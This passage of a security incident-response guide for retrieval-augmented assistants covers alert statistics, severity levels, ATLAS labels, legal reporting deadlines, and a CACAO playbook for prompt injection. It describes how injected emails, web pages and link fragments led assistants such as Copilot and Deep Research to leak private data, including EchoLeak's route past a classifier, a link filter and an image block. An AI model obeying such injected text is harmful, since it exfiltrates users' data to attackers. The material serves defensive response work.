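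A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6% and gives the team something to investigate. The team must not keep repeating the test until a batch has no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a single batch of 300 has about a 5% chance of having no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten batches has none is about 40%.

### Severity levels

An attack's technique is a poor guide to its seriousness, since the same injected sentence may do nothing in one session and send out a customer file in the next. A RAG operator can rate severity by effect instead:

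| Level | Effect | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked attempt | The model ignores an instruction on a retailer's page | Review on the next working day |
| 2 | Successful manipulation | The assistant promises a ninety-year warranty | On-call analyst, at once |
| 3 | Unauthorised action | The assistant issues a refund nobody approved | Incident commander, at once |
| 4 | Data exposed | A customer receives another customer's order history | Incident commander and lawyers, at once |

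The team assigns the case the highest level it has reached. If the team cannot tell from the logs whether data leaked, it should assume level 4 until it can, because some legal deadlines may already be running.

The levels are only a starting point. CoSAI also recommends considering the number of people affected, the business impact and the legal exposure. An answer that tells customers to descale a kettle with a dangerous mixture of chemicals is formally level 2 but more urgent than the leak of one order number. The incident commander should be free to raise a level for physical danger, irreversible harm or many victims.

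### Labelling the incident with ATLAS

MITRE gives each technique in ATLAS a number, which lets organisations compare cases even if they use different names. The version of July 2026 covers all the attacks in this report. CoSAI's case studies and design chapters claim to use ATLAS too, but their numbers look different:

| Incident | ATLAS number | CoSAI's closest number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | AML.T0051.000 | AT1070 |
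| Indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051.001 | AT1070 or AT1051 |
| Knowledge-base poisoning | AML.T0070 | AT1050 |
| Memory poisoning | AML.T0080.000 | AT1081 |
| Model extraction | AML.T0024.002 | AT1005 |
| Knowledge-base extraction | AML.T0085.000 | AT1005 |
| Altered configuration of an AI agent | AML.T0081 | AT1091 |
| System prompt revealed | AML.T0056 | None |
| Unauthorised tool call | AML.T0053 | AT1090 |
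| Data sent out through a tool | AML.T0086 | None |
| Data sent out in an image's address | AML.T0077 | None |

CoSAI's "AT" numbers are not current ATLAS identifiers, which begin with "AML.T". CoSAI also uses them inconsistently. AT1081 means goal hijacking in one case study and a feedback loop in another, and AT1040 can mean evading a safety filter or reconstructing training data. The Capital One case study also lists numbers such as T1190 under the heading "ATLAS", but these come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attacks. A team that copies any of these numbers into its case records will not be able to match them with other organisations' reports.

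One incident usually needs several MITRE ATLAS technique IDs. If a retailer's web page makes the assistant email a customer file to a stranger, the record should include AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053 and AML.T0086. The name "AI Agent Context Poisoning" can be confusing because that technique covers memory and chat threads but not the knowledge base, which has its own entry.

MITRE also labels techniques by maturity, but these labels should not influence triage. It labels system prompt extraction "Feasible", which is below "Demonstrated" and "Realized", although Kevin Liu extracted Bing Chat's system prompt in 2023.

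### Reporting deadlines in December 2026

Several laws can apply to one incident, each with its own trigger. The table lists the main deadlines under European Union rules and the planned deadlines in the United States. Lawyers have to decide which apply.

| Law | Who reports | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
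| NIS2, Article 23 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that notification |
| DORA, Article 19, and Delegated Regulation 2025/301 | Financial companies | Classifying the incident as major, and becoming aware of it | 4 hours after classification, and at most 24 hours after awareness | Second report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the latest interim report |
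| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and a serious incident | Immediately, and at most 15 days after awareness | Completion of the first report, if it was incomplete |
| CIRCIA (US), not yet in force | Covered companies in critical sectors | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours | Updates; ransom payments within 24 hours of paying |

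The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is relevant to almost any assistant with European customers. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, considers an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Suppose an alert reaches the kettle manufacturer at 10:00 on Tuesday, 1 December, and at 14:00 an analyst confirms that a customer received someone else's order history. The company then has until 14:00 on Friday to report the breach. It cannot gain time by leaving the alert unread, because the Board expects a prompt investigation. If a supplier that processes the data finds the breach, it must tell the company without undue delay.

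The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration as well as leaks, so a false memory entry about a customer may qualify. An entry about descaling tips is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and the company would only have to document it, but a false allergy in a clinic's assistant could be reportable. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours, but companies should keep to 72 unless an amendment takes effect.

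NIS2 is the EU's directive on the security of important sectors. Its annexes include the manufacture of electrical equipment, so a maker of electric kettles with 50 or more employees would normally fall under it. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. One false warranty answer would not meet that test. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so procedures differ.

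Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must submit its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the bank becomes aware of an incident at 09:00 and classifies it as major at 15:00, the report is due at 19:00. If it classifies the incident at 07:00 the next morning, the report is due at 09:00. If it classifies the incident after the 24 hours have passed, the report is due four hours after classification.

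Article 73 of the AI Act applies to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. Providers must report a death within 10 days, and a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days. A kettle support assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a RAG system that screens job applicants could. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

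Under the Act's original timetable, Article 73 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The proposal would delay the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. Providers should therefore check both sets of dates in the current consolidated Act before deciding that they have no duty to report.

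CoSAI cites the strict timelines in the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but these do not bind companies yet. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) explains that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations and that the duties begin only once the final rule is published and in effect. This is expected in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). All 50 states already have their own laws on notifying people of data breaches.

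Companies can report to CISA voluntarily in the meantime. Mascellino reports that the agency's new form, released in November, uses ATT&CK terms to describe attackers' behaviour. Some ATLAS entries give an ATT&CK equivalent, but the entry for prompt injection does not, so a company reporting an injection should also explain it in plain words.

The case record needs separate fields for the times of the alert, awareness and any classification, because a single "incident time" would produce wrong deadlines. It should also contain the reasons for each decision not to report. A team can report before finishing its replay tests, because the GDPR lets organisations supply information in phases and the AI Act allows an incomplete initial report.

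## The playbook for prompt injection

The team moves from the triage playbook to this one when an injected instruction is the likely cause of an alert. By then the team has copied the evidence and, if data might have been leaving the system, switched off the assistant's tools and outbound links. The team still has to contain the attack according to its route, find out what the attack did, remove the instruction and reopen the service. How much of this the team can automate depends largely on how often the detection rules are wrong.

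### Signs of an injection

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier flags a prompt or a retrieved chunk | A retailer's page contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants | It misses new wordings and flags innocent text |
| A tool call does not fit the request | A customer asks about descaling, and the assistant opens the order database | It misses attacks that change only the answer |
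| The output has an unexpected link, image or encoded text | A warranty answer ends with an image from an unknown website | Attackers can send data through a trusted website |
| A decoy record appears where it should not | The address of an invented customer turns up in an outgoing email | It catches only attackers who take that record |

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends using classifiers built on language models and checking for text close in meaning to known attacks. The classifier also reads the attacker's text, so an injection can target it, and CoSAI asks for strong security controls on such monitors. The classifier should have no tools, and the surrounding software should accept only fixed answers from it, such as "flag" or "pass".

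A useful check on tool calls is to trace where each argument came from. If the assistant is about to email an address that appears on a web page it has just read, but not in the customer's account or messages, the address probably came from the page. Software can make this comparison without judging whether the page's wording is suspicious.

Checks on output should cover the raw text and every way of writing a link. *Trust No AI*, a 2024 survey of prompt injection, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the assistant used invisible characters to put text from the user's inbox into a clickable link. According to the survey, a researcher found the flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July.

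A decoy is an invented record that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The kettle manufacturer could add a fictitious customer with her own email address and search every output and tool call for that address. The company should tell the people who maintain the database, or one of them may think the record is an error and delete it. The record should also resemble something an attacker would want, because an attacker may ignore one that looks uninteresting.

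### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an assistant receives 200,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

| | Malicious | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 199,900 | 200,000 |
| Alerts | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |
| No alert | 10 | about 198,900 | about 198,910 |

Only about 8% of the alerts are real:

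share of real alerts = 90 / (90 + 0.005 × 199,900) ≈ 0.083

Most alerts are false because the 0.5% false-alarm rate applies to benign prompts, which outnumber malicious ones by almost 2,000 to one. For half of the alerts to be real, that rate would have to fall by a factor of eleven, to about 0.045%. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 91 hours, or more than eleven full shifts, to review one day's alerts.

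The system should therefore not suspend an account automatically after a single alert. That rule would lock out up to 1,000 innocent users a day and still miss ten attacks. If false alarms occur at random, a user who sends 20 prompts has about a one in ten chance of triggering at least one.

A milder automatic response, which is reasonable, is to answer a flagged prompt with tools switched off and links removed. Most customers whose prompts are flagged by mistake would notice little, since a question about descaling needs neither tools nor links. Automatically withholding every flagged document is riskier, because anyone able to comment on the warranty page could then get it withheld by adding an obviously suspicious sentence.

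Combining signals helps analysts decide which alerts to read first. Suppose a flagged prompt leads to an unexpected tool call or link in 80% of the detected attacks and 2% of the false alarms. An alert that requires both signs would fire about 92 times a day, and 72 of those alerts, or 78%, would be real. The other 18 detected attacks would not trigger this alert but still need periodic review, because some may have produced false answers without using a tool or link.

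Scanning documents before indexing them produces far fewer alerts than scanning every prompt. At the same error rate, an index of 2,000 harmless chunks would give about ten false alarms in total, which a person can check in an hour. Scanning before indexing does not cover web pages and emails that the assistant fetches while it answers.

### Containment by route

CoSAI summarises a case study of three attacks on ChatGPT. In the first, text hidden in the appendix or metadata of an academic paper made the model's peer review more favourable. In the second, a web page made the model recommend an invented product in reply to an unrelated academic question. In the third, the researchers wrote instructions into a custom version of ChatGPT, which then kept recommending a brand of shoes.

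| Route | First action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed the instruction | Suspend the session | The instruction usually reaches no other session |
| The assistant read it in a chunk, page, email or file | Close outbound channels, then withhold the content | Other users may retrieve the same text |
| It is in the system prompt or an AI agent's configuration | Disable that instance of the assistant | It affects every answer |
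| Unknown | Switch off tools and outbound channels | This limits the harm from any route |

CoSAI classes the academic paper as user input because a user uploads it. Under its sample playbook, the team would then suspend the reviewer's session, even though the reviewer may be a victim. The team should ask who wrote the instruction and treat uploaded files as outside content. A customer may also enter text copied from a website without noticing what it contains, so there is good reason to suspend the session but leave the account open until an analyst has spoken to the customer.

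When the injected text came from outside content, the team first closes the outbound channels, which are links, images and any tool that can send data. This keeps data from leaving even if there is a second copy of the text, which withholding one chunk would not do. CoSAI's sample instead lets the team re-rank the retrieved documents, but a lower-ranked chunk stays in the index and may come first again for a different question. If the text came from a live web page, there may be no chunk to withhold, so the team blocks the page's address.

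An altered system prompt usually means that somebody gained access to the configuration. The team should also start its ordinary playbook for a compromised account, or the intruder may alter the prompt again after it is restored.

### What the injection read, sent and changed

| What to establish | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What the assistant read | The full input of each affected answer, including tool results |
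| What it sent | Raw outputs, tool calls, and requests for links and images |
| What it changed | Calls that write, such as refunds, edited files, tickets and memory entries |
| Who else it affected | Other answers that used the same chunk, page or email |

If a channel was open and no log shows what went through it, the team should assume that everything in the affected inputs was leaked. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so 2,000 characters in a link can hold about 1,500 characters of plain English, enough for several customers' addresses. The team can often decode the link to find out exactly what the attacker received. Memory entries that the injection wrote need a separate playbook, which the team runs after this one.

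The place to look for outgoing data depends on which machine made the request. Researchers have demonstrated at least three versions against well-known products:

| Case | How the data left | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | The user clicked a link | The user's browser and the company network |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | The user's program loaded an image through a Microsoft service | A request to Microsoft on the user's side, and the onward request on Microsoft's |
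| ShadowLeak, 2025 | ChatGPT's Deep Research tool visited the attacker's address | The provider's servers |

In the ShadowLeak attack, a crafted email told a hosted assistant to search the user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request came from the provider's side, so the victim's browser and device logs might contain no trace of it. For a hosted assistant, a clean firewall log is therefore weak evidence that no data was stolen, and the response team has to ask the provider for its records. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and the provider fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that anyone used it against real victims.

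Next, the team revokes credentials. It should change any password or key that appeared in an affected input, such as a spare-parts system password in a support note, even if there is no log of it leaving the system. An injection does not automatically reveal the assistant's own login token, because the surrounding software normally holds it without showing it to the model. The team should still revoke that token if it appeared in any input or output, or if somebody used it from an unfamiliar machine.

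Microsoft published a guide to investigating such cases in March 2026. In its example, a finance analyst receives a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. The attacker has put an instruction after the # sign in the link. Browsers do not send this part of an address to the news site's server, but the summarising tool copies the whole address into the model's input, and the summary turns out negative. An investigator who examines only the article will miss the instruction, because it is in the link.

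The guide has five steps:

| Step | Main actions in the example |
|---|---|
| Gain visibility | Find out which AI tools staff use and which sensitive files are involved |
| Monitor prompt activity | Log interactions with sensitive data, and strip hidden parts of links |
| Secure access | Block unapproved tools and limit what the rest can open |
| Investigate and respond | Connect AI activity with web addresses and file access; block users or change permissions |
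| Continuous oversight | Keep a list of approved tools and train staff to question AI output |

The fourth step is the most useful for a RAG operator. A negative summary or a strange web address is weak evidence by itself, but an analyst who finds both in the same session has a good lead. The first three steps are mostly preparation that a company should complete before an incident. The example has no step for copying evidence before containment or for deleting the email with the link. Microsoft assigns its own products to every step, so customers of other vendors have to work out equivalents. Microsoft also promises too much when it says that with these controls hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries", since an attacker can put the same instruction in the visible article.

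### Why a new filter rule is not eradication

A rule that blocks the attacker's sentence is often the quickest repair after an incident, and it is worth adding because it may stop exact copies while the team works. But the instruction is still in the document, and a slightly different version can pass the filter. To eradicate the injection, the team has to remove the text from its source, along with its chunks, cached answers and other copies. If the source is a stored document, the playbook for a poisoned knowledge base covers the clean-up. If it is an email, the team deletes it from every mailbox that received it. If it is somebody else's web page, the team blocks the page and informs the owner.

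*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to rely on filters. It tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers could make many attempts, which a company can partly prevent by limiting queries. Still, a detector's 90% catch rate on last year's attacks is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who tests each new wording against it.

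Changes to the system's design last longer, because they limit the harm even when the model follows the instruction:

| Design change | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Do not display outside links or images | Data leaving in a web address that the user's program opens | Data leaving through tools |
| Keep outside emails and pages out of answers that use private documents | An outsider's text steering what the assistant does with private data | False or biased answers |
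| Let the email tool write only to the customer's registered address | Email to a stranger | A misleading email to the customer |
| Require a person's approval for refunds and deletions | Unapproved changes | Approval by somebody who does not read the request |
| Remove hidden text and the part of a link after # | Instructions that readers cannot see | Instructions in visible text |

Amazon chose the first option for its Q assistant, which an attacker could have used to send out data through links. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon stopped displaying links altogether. If the kettle manufacturer did the same, it would lose its links to manuals. It could keep most of the benefit by having the application add links from a fixed list, so that the model picks a manual by number and never writes a web address.

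Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, also suggest putting outside text between tags and instructing the model never to obey anything inside them. This may stop some attacks, but it depends on the model following that instruction rather than the attacker's, so it should not be the only protection.

### A complete CACAO file

The file below has ten action steps, plus start, switch and end steps that only control the order. The triage playbook calls this file by its `id`.

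```json
{
  "type": "playbook",
  "spec_version": "cacao-2.0",
  "id": "playbook--e4b7190c-5a2d-4f68-9c31-d07b8e2f46a5",
  "name": "Respond to prompt injection",
  "description": "Run after triage has copied the evidence.",
  "playbook_types": ["investigation", "mitigation", "remediation"],
  "playbook_activities": [
    "identify-indicators",
    "restrict-access",
    "eliminate-risk",
    "analyze-collected-data",
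    "restore-data",
    "configure-systems",
    "replay-test",
    "restore-capabilities"
  ],
  "created_by": "identity--b25e90d7-c834-4f1a-8d63-47fa1e0b9c52",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "impact": 50,
  "playbook_variables": {
    "__case_id__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Case number from triage",
      "external": true
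    },
    "__injection_route__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "user_input, outside_content, configuration or unknown",
      "value": "unknown"
    },
    "__session_id__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Session in which the user typed the instruction"
    },
    "__source_id__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Log identifier of the chunk, page, email or file"
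    },
    "__instance_id__": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Assistant with the altered configuration"
    }
  },
  "authentication_info_definitions": {
    "http-basic--3fa690d8-e7b1-4c54-a09d-162c8bf5e7d3": {
      "type": "http-basic",
      "name": "Login for the assistant's controls",
      "kms": true,
      "kms_key_identifier": "assistant-controls"
    }
  },
  "agent_definitions": {
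    "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14": {
      "type": "security-category",
      "name": "Orchestration program",
      "category": ["orchestrator"]
    },
    "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413": {
      "type": "group",
      "name": "Security operations centre"
    },
    "group--f2709ca4-3d5b-4e86-b1f8-8e4a6d07c359": {
      "type": "group",
      "name": "IT operations"
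    },
    "group--0c95e6b8-fa12-4738-8d6e-a73b50d9f1e4": {
      "type": "group",
      "name": "Assistant engineering team"
    },
    "individual--4a7c92e5-b03f-4d18-9e6a-f5c1d0837b2e": {
      "type": "individual",
      "name": "Incident commander"
    }
  },
  "target_definitions": {
    "http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5": {
      "type": "http-api",
      "name": "Assistant controls",
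      "address": { "dname": ["controls.example.com"] },
      "port": "443",
      "authentication_info": "http-basic--3fa690d8-e7b1-4c54-a09d-162c8bf5e7d3"
    }
  },
  "workflow_start": "start--b3d81f60-7c2e-4a95-8e14-f06a9c5d72b1",
  "workflow_exception": "action--1b8ca7f4-95e2-4036-a5bd-f69d0e2c4873",
  "workflow": {
    "start--b3d81f60-7c2e-4a95-8e14-f06a9c5d72b1": {
      "type": "start",
      "on_completion": "action--6c0f2ea9-518d-4b37-9a62-d3e7840bf15c"
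    },
    "action--6c0f2ea9-518d-4b37-9a62-d3e7840bf15c": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Identify the route",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Find the instruction in the logged input for case __case_id__:value. Record who wrote it, its route and the matching identifier.",
          "playbook_activity": "identify-indicators"
        }
      ],
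      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "out_args": ["__injection_route__", "__session_id__", "__source_id__", "__instance_id__"],
      "timeout": 900000,
      "on_success": "switch-condition--e95a7d14-03cb-4f68-b27e-1a8c60f3d942",
      "on_failure": "switch-condition--e95a7d14-03cb-4f68-b27e-1a8c60f3d942"
    },
    "switch-condition--e95a7d14-03cb-4f68-b27e-1a8c60f3d942": {
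      "type": "switch-condition",
      "name": "Contain by route",
      "switch": "__injection_route__:value",
      "cases": {
        "user_input": "action--24b7c8f1-e60d-4395-a81b-95fd3c7e0a26",
        "outside_content": "action--d70e93b5-4a1f-4826-8cf7-b2059e6d31ca",
        "configuration": "action--90b5f7d2-ce83-4160-b94a-2f7d8e1c053b",
        "default": "action--5ad2c06f-8b97-4e31-9f08-71c4b3e6da50"
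      },
      "on_completion": "action--fb3860c9-27e4-4a7d-85d1-0c9e6b14f7a2"
    },
    "action--24b7c8f1-e60d-4395-a81b-95fd3c7e0a26": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Suspend the session",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/sessions/suspend?id=__session_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
        }
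      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_completion": "end--8fa1d03e-b756-4c29-9d40-6e2b17c8a5f3"
    },
    "end--8fa1d03e-b756-4c29-9d40-6e2b17c8a5f3": { "type": "end" },
    "action--d70e93b5-4a1f-4826-8cf7-b2059e6d31ca": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Close channels and withhold the content",
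      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/outbound/block HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
        },
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/sources/withhold?id=__source_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
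      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_completion": "end--3e6c52a8-19d7-4fb0-a3e5-c7810b4f9d26"
    },
    "end--3e6c52a8-19d7-4fb0-a3e5-c7810b4f9d26": { "type": "end" },
    "action--90b5f7d2-ce83-4160-b94a-2f7d8e1c053b": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Disable the instance",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
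          "command": "POST /v1/instances/disable?id=__instance_id__:value HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_completion": "end--c1487ea6-5f20-4d9b-8b73-ea0f36d592c8"
    },
    "end--c1487ea6-5f20-4d9b-8b73-ea0f36d592c8": { "type": "end" },
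    "action--5ad2c06f-8b97-4e31-9f08-71c4b3e6da50": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Switch off tools and outbound channels",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/outbound/block HTTP/1.1",
          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
        },
        {
          "type": "http-api",
          "command": "POST /v1/tools/disable HTTP/1.1",
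          "playbook_activity": "eliminate-risk"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "security-category--63e8d1b7-a04c-4f52-97e6-c5b90f2d8a14",
      "targets": ["http-api--b80d4f7e-61c9-4a25-9c3f-d4e7182a06b5"],
      "timeout": 60000,
      "on_completion": "end--07f9b4e3-6ad1-4852-bc16-d83e5a2097fc"
    },
    "end--07f9b4e3-6ad1-4852-bc16-d83e5a2097fc": { "type": "end" },
    "action--fb3860c9-27e4-4a7d-85d1-0c9e6b14f7a2": {
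      "type": "action",
      "name": "Establish what happened",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "List what every affected session read, sent and changed. Report exposed credentials to IT operations at once.",
          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--5d0c7e1a-93b4-4f26-8a1d-7c2e60b9f413",
      "timeout": 14400000,
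      "on_completion": "action--4917ead5-d0b8-4c63-a27f-e5b6032f8c9d"
    },
    "action--4917ead5-d0b8-4c63-a27f-e5b6032f8c9d": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Revoke exposed credentials",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Revoke every credential listed in case __case_id__:value. Confirm that the old ones no longer work.",
          "playbook_activity": "restrict-access"
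        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--f2709ca4-3d5b-4e86-b1f8-8e4a6d07c359",
      "timeout": 3600000,
      "on_completion": "action--a2c4f58b-7e19-4db6-90a3-3b8f7d60e1c5"
    },
    "action--a2c4f58b-7e19-4db6-90a3-3b8f7d60e1c5": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Remove the instruction and limit a repeat",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Remove the instruction from its source, chunks, caches and other copies. If a user typed it, record that there is no source to clean.",
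          "playbook_activity": "restore-data"
        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Make the design change that the incident commander has approved.",
          "playbook_activity": "configure-systems"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "group--0c95e6b8-fa12-4738-8d6e-a73b50d9f1e4",
      "timeout": 259200000,
      "on_completion": "action--7d5eb031-f48a-4927-b6c9-08a1e3d5f274"
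    },
    "action--7d5eb031-f48a-4927-b6c9-08a1e3d5f274": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Test and reopen",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Have the team run replay tests and ordinary questions on an isolated copy. If either goes wrong, mark this step as failed.",
          "playbook_activity": "replay-test"
        },
        {
          "type": "manual",
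          "command": "Have the team lift the restrictions one at a time, leaving tools that send or change data until last.",
          "playbook_activity": "restore-capabilities"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "individual--4a7c92e5-b03f-4d18-9e6a-f5c1d0837b2e",
      "timeout": 172800000,
      "on_completion": "end--e06d39c7-12b5-4f8e-8a94-5cf7b08d6e13"
    },
    "end--e06d39c7-12b5-4f8e-8a94-5cf7b08d6e13": { "type": "end" },
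    "action--1b8ca7f4-95e2-4036-a5bd-f69d0e2c4873": {
      "type": "action",
      "name": "Take over after a failed step",
      "commands": [
        {
          "type": "manual",
          "command": "Find out which step failed, keep the restrictions on and direct the response by hand.",
          "playbook_activity": "analyze-collected-data"
        }
      ],
      "agent": "individual--4a7c92e5-b03f-4d18-9e6a-f5c1d0837b2e",
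      "on_completion": "end--d59f2e60-c3a7-4b14-9e28-70b6f1a4c8de"
    },
    "end--d59f2e60-c3a7-4b14-9e28-70b6f1a4c8de": { "type": "end" }
  }
}
```

An orchestration program runs the containment commands because they are urgent and reversible. People carry out the other steps. IT operations should check what else depends on a shared credential before revoking it. An analyst identifies the injection's route because the decision depends on who wrote the instruction, and software often cannot determine that.

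The web commands contain only identifiers from the logs. The injected text never enters a variable, so an attacker cannot use it to alter a command. The addresses after `POST` are invented, and another company would replace them with the addresses of its own controls. Triage may already have blocked the outbound channels, so the controls must accept the same command twice without reporting an error.

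The target's `port` is 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. If the author leaves it out, CACAO defaults to port 80, which is normally unencrypted. The password is in a separate key store, and the file contains only the name the orchestration program uses to look it up. Jordan and Thomson do not allow a record that uses a key store to also contain a username or password.

If a containment command fails, for example because the analyst forgot to enter the session's identifier, the incident commander takes over. The commander also takes over if the replay test fails, so the playbook cannot reopen the service after a failed test. The time limits for the longest path add up to a little over 125 hours, within the seven days that triage allows. Most of that time is for the design change, which may take engineers three days. The restrictions stay on during that work.

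The `impact` score of 50 is a judgement, because the playbook may suspend one session or disable a whole assistant, and a single number has to cover both. A team can check the file's structure against the official JSON schemas, which a committee member links to in *CACAO Schema* (2024), a discussion on the OASIS committee's mailing list.

### EchoLeak against the playbook

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) is a demanding test for this playbook. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft made an initial fix in April, completed it on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June. Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a customer, so the comparison below is based on a hypothetical company compromised before the fix.

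The attack got past three safeguards in turn:

1. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email because it read like a business request to its human recipient.
2. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links from answers but missed a less common style, in which the address stands apart from the link's text. The attacker used that style for an image, which the user's program loads without a click.
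3. The user's program blocked images from unknown websites, but it trusted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request.

The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Copilot then put private details from the employee's files into the image's address, and the Teams service passed them on.

| Playbook step | Likely result | What would have helped |
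|---|---|---|
| Detection | No alert from the classifier | A check on addresses in the final output, or a decoy file |
| Identify the route | The answer does not mention the email, because the email asked Copilot not to | A log of everything Copilot retrieved |
| Close outbound channels | A block on unknown websites fails | A block on all images |
| Establish what left | The network log shows a request to Microsoft | The full address, and Microsoft's own records |
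| Revoke credentials | Works as usual | A list of files in the affected inputs |
| Remove the instruction | The email may be in several mailboxes | A search across the whole company |
| Limit a repeat | The customer cannot repair Copilot | Microsoft's fix, and a setting that keeps outside email away from Copilot |

Detection is the weakest point, because an employee who saw a broken image in an otherwise normal answer would be unlikely to call the security team. A decoy file, such as an invented merger plan with a unique code word, might have worked better than usual here, because the email contained instructions for Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details it could find. Any output with the code word would have raised an alert.

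After detecting the attack, a customer would have depended mostly on logs and settings that Microsoft controlled. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. Without such an option, the only sure way to contain the attack would have been to turn Copilot off for the affected employees. Customers also had no public warning for about five months. A customer that had already blocked all images in Copilot's answers, or kept outside email out of Copilot's searches, would have been safe from the version of the attack that required no click.

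Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI product in use. However, the Copilot flaw of February 2024 also let an email extract private data from an inbox, though it required the user to click a link and EchoLeak did not.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores help a company decide how quickly to install a fix, but they don't measure what happened in a particular case. If the attack had exposed one employee's files, the incident would have been level 4 on the triage scale, whichever score the team used.

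## The playbook for a poisoned knowledge base

The triage playbook leads here when a bad answer came from a stored document that someone wrote or changed without authorization. Hiding that document from search may stop the false answer within minutes. The rest takes longer because there may be other planted texts, the original may still be in the wiki or on the website it came from, and some users have already acted on what the assistant told them.

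### What a planted text has to do

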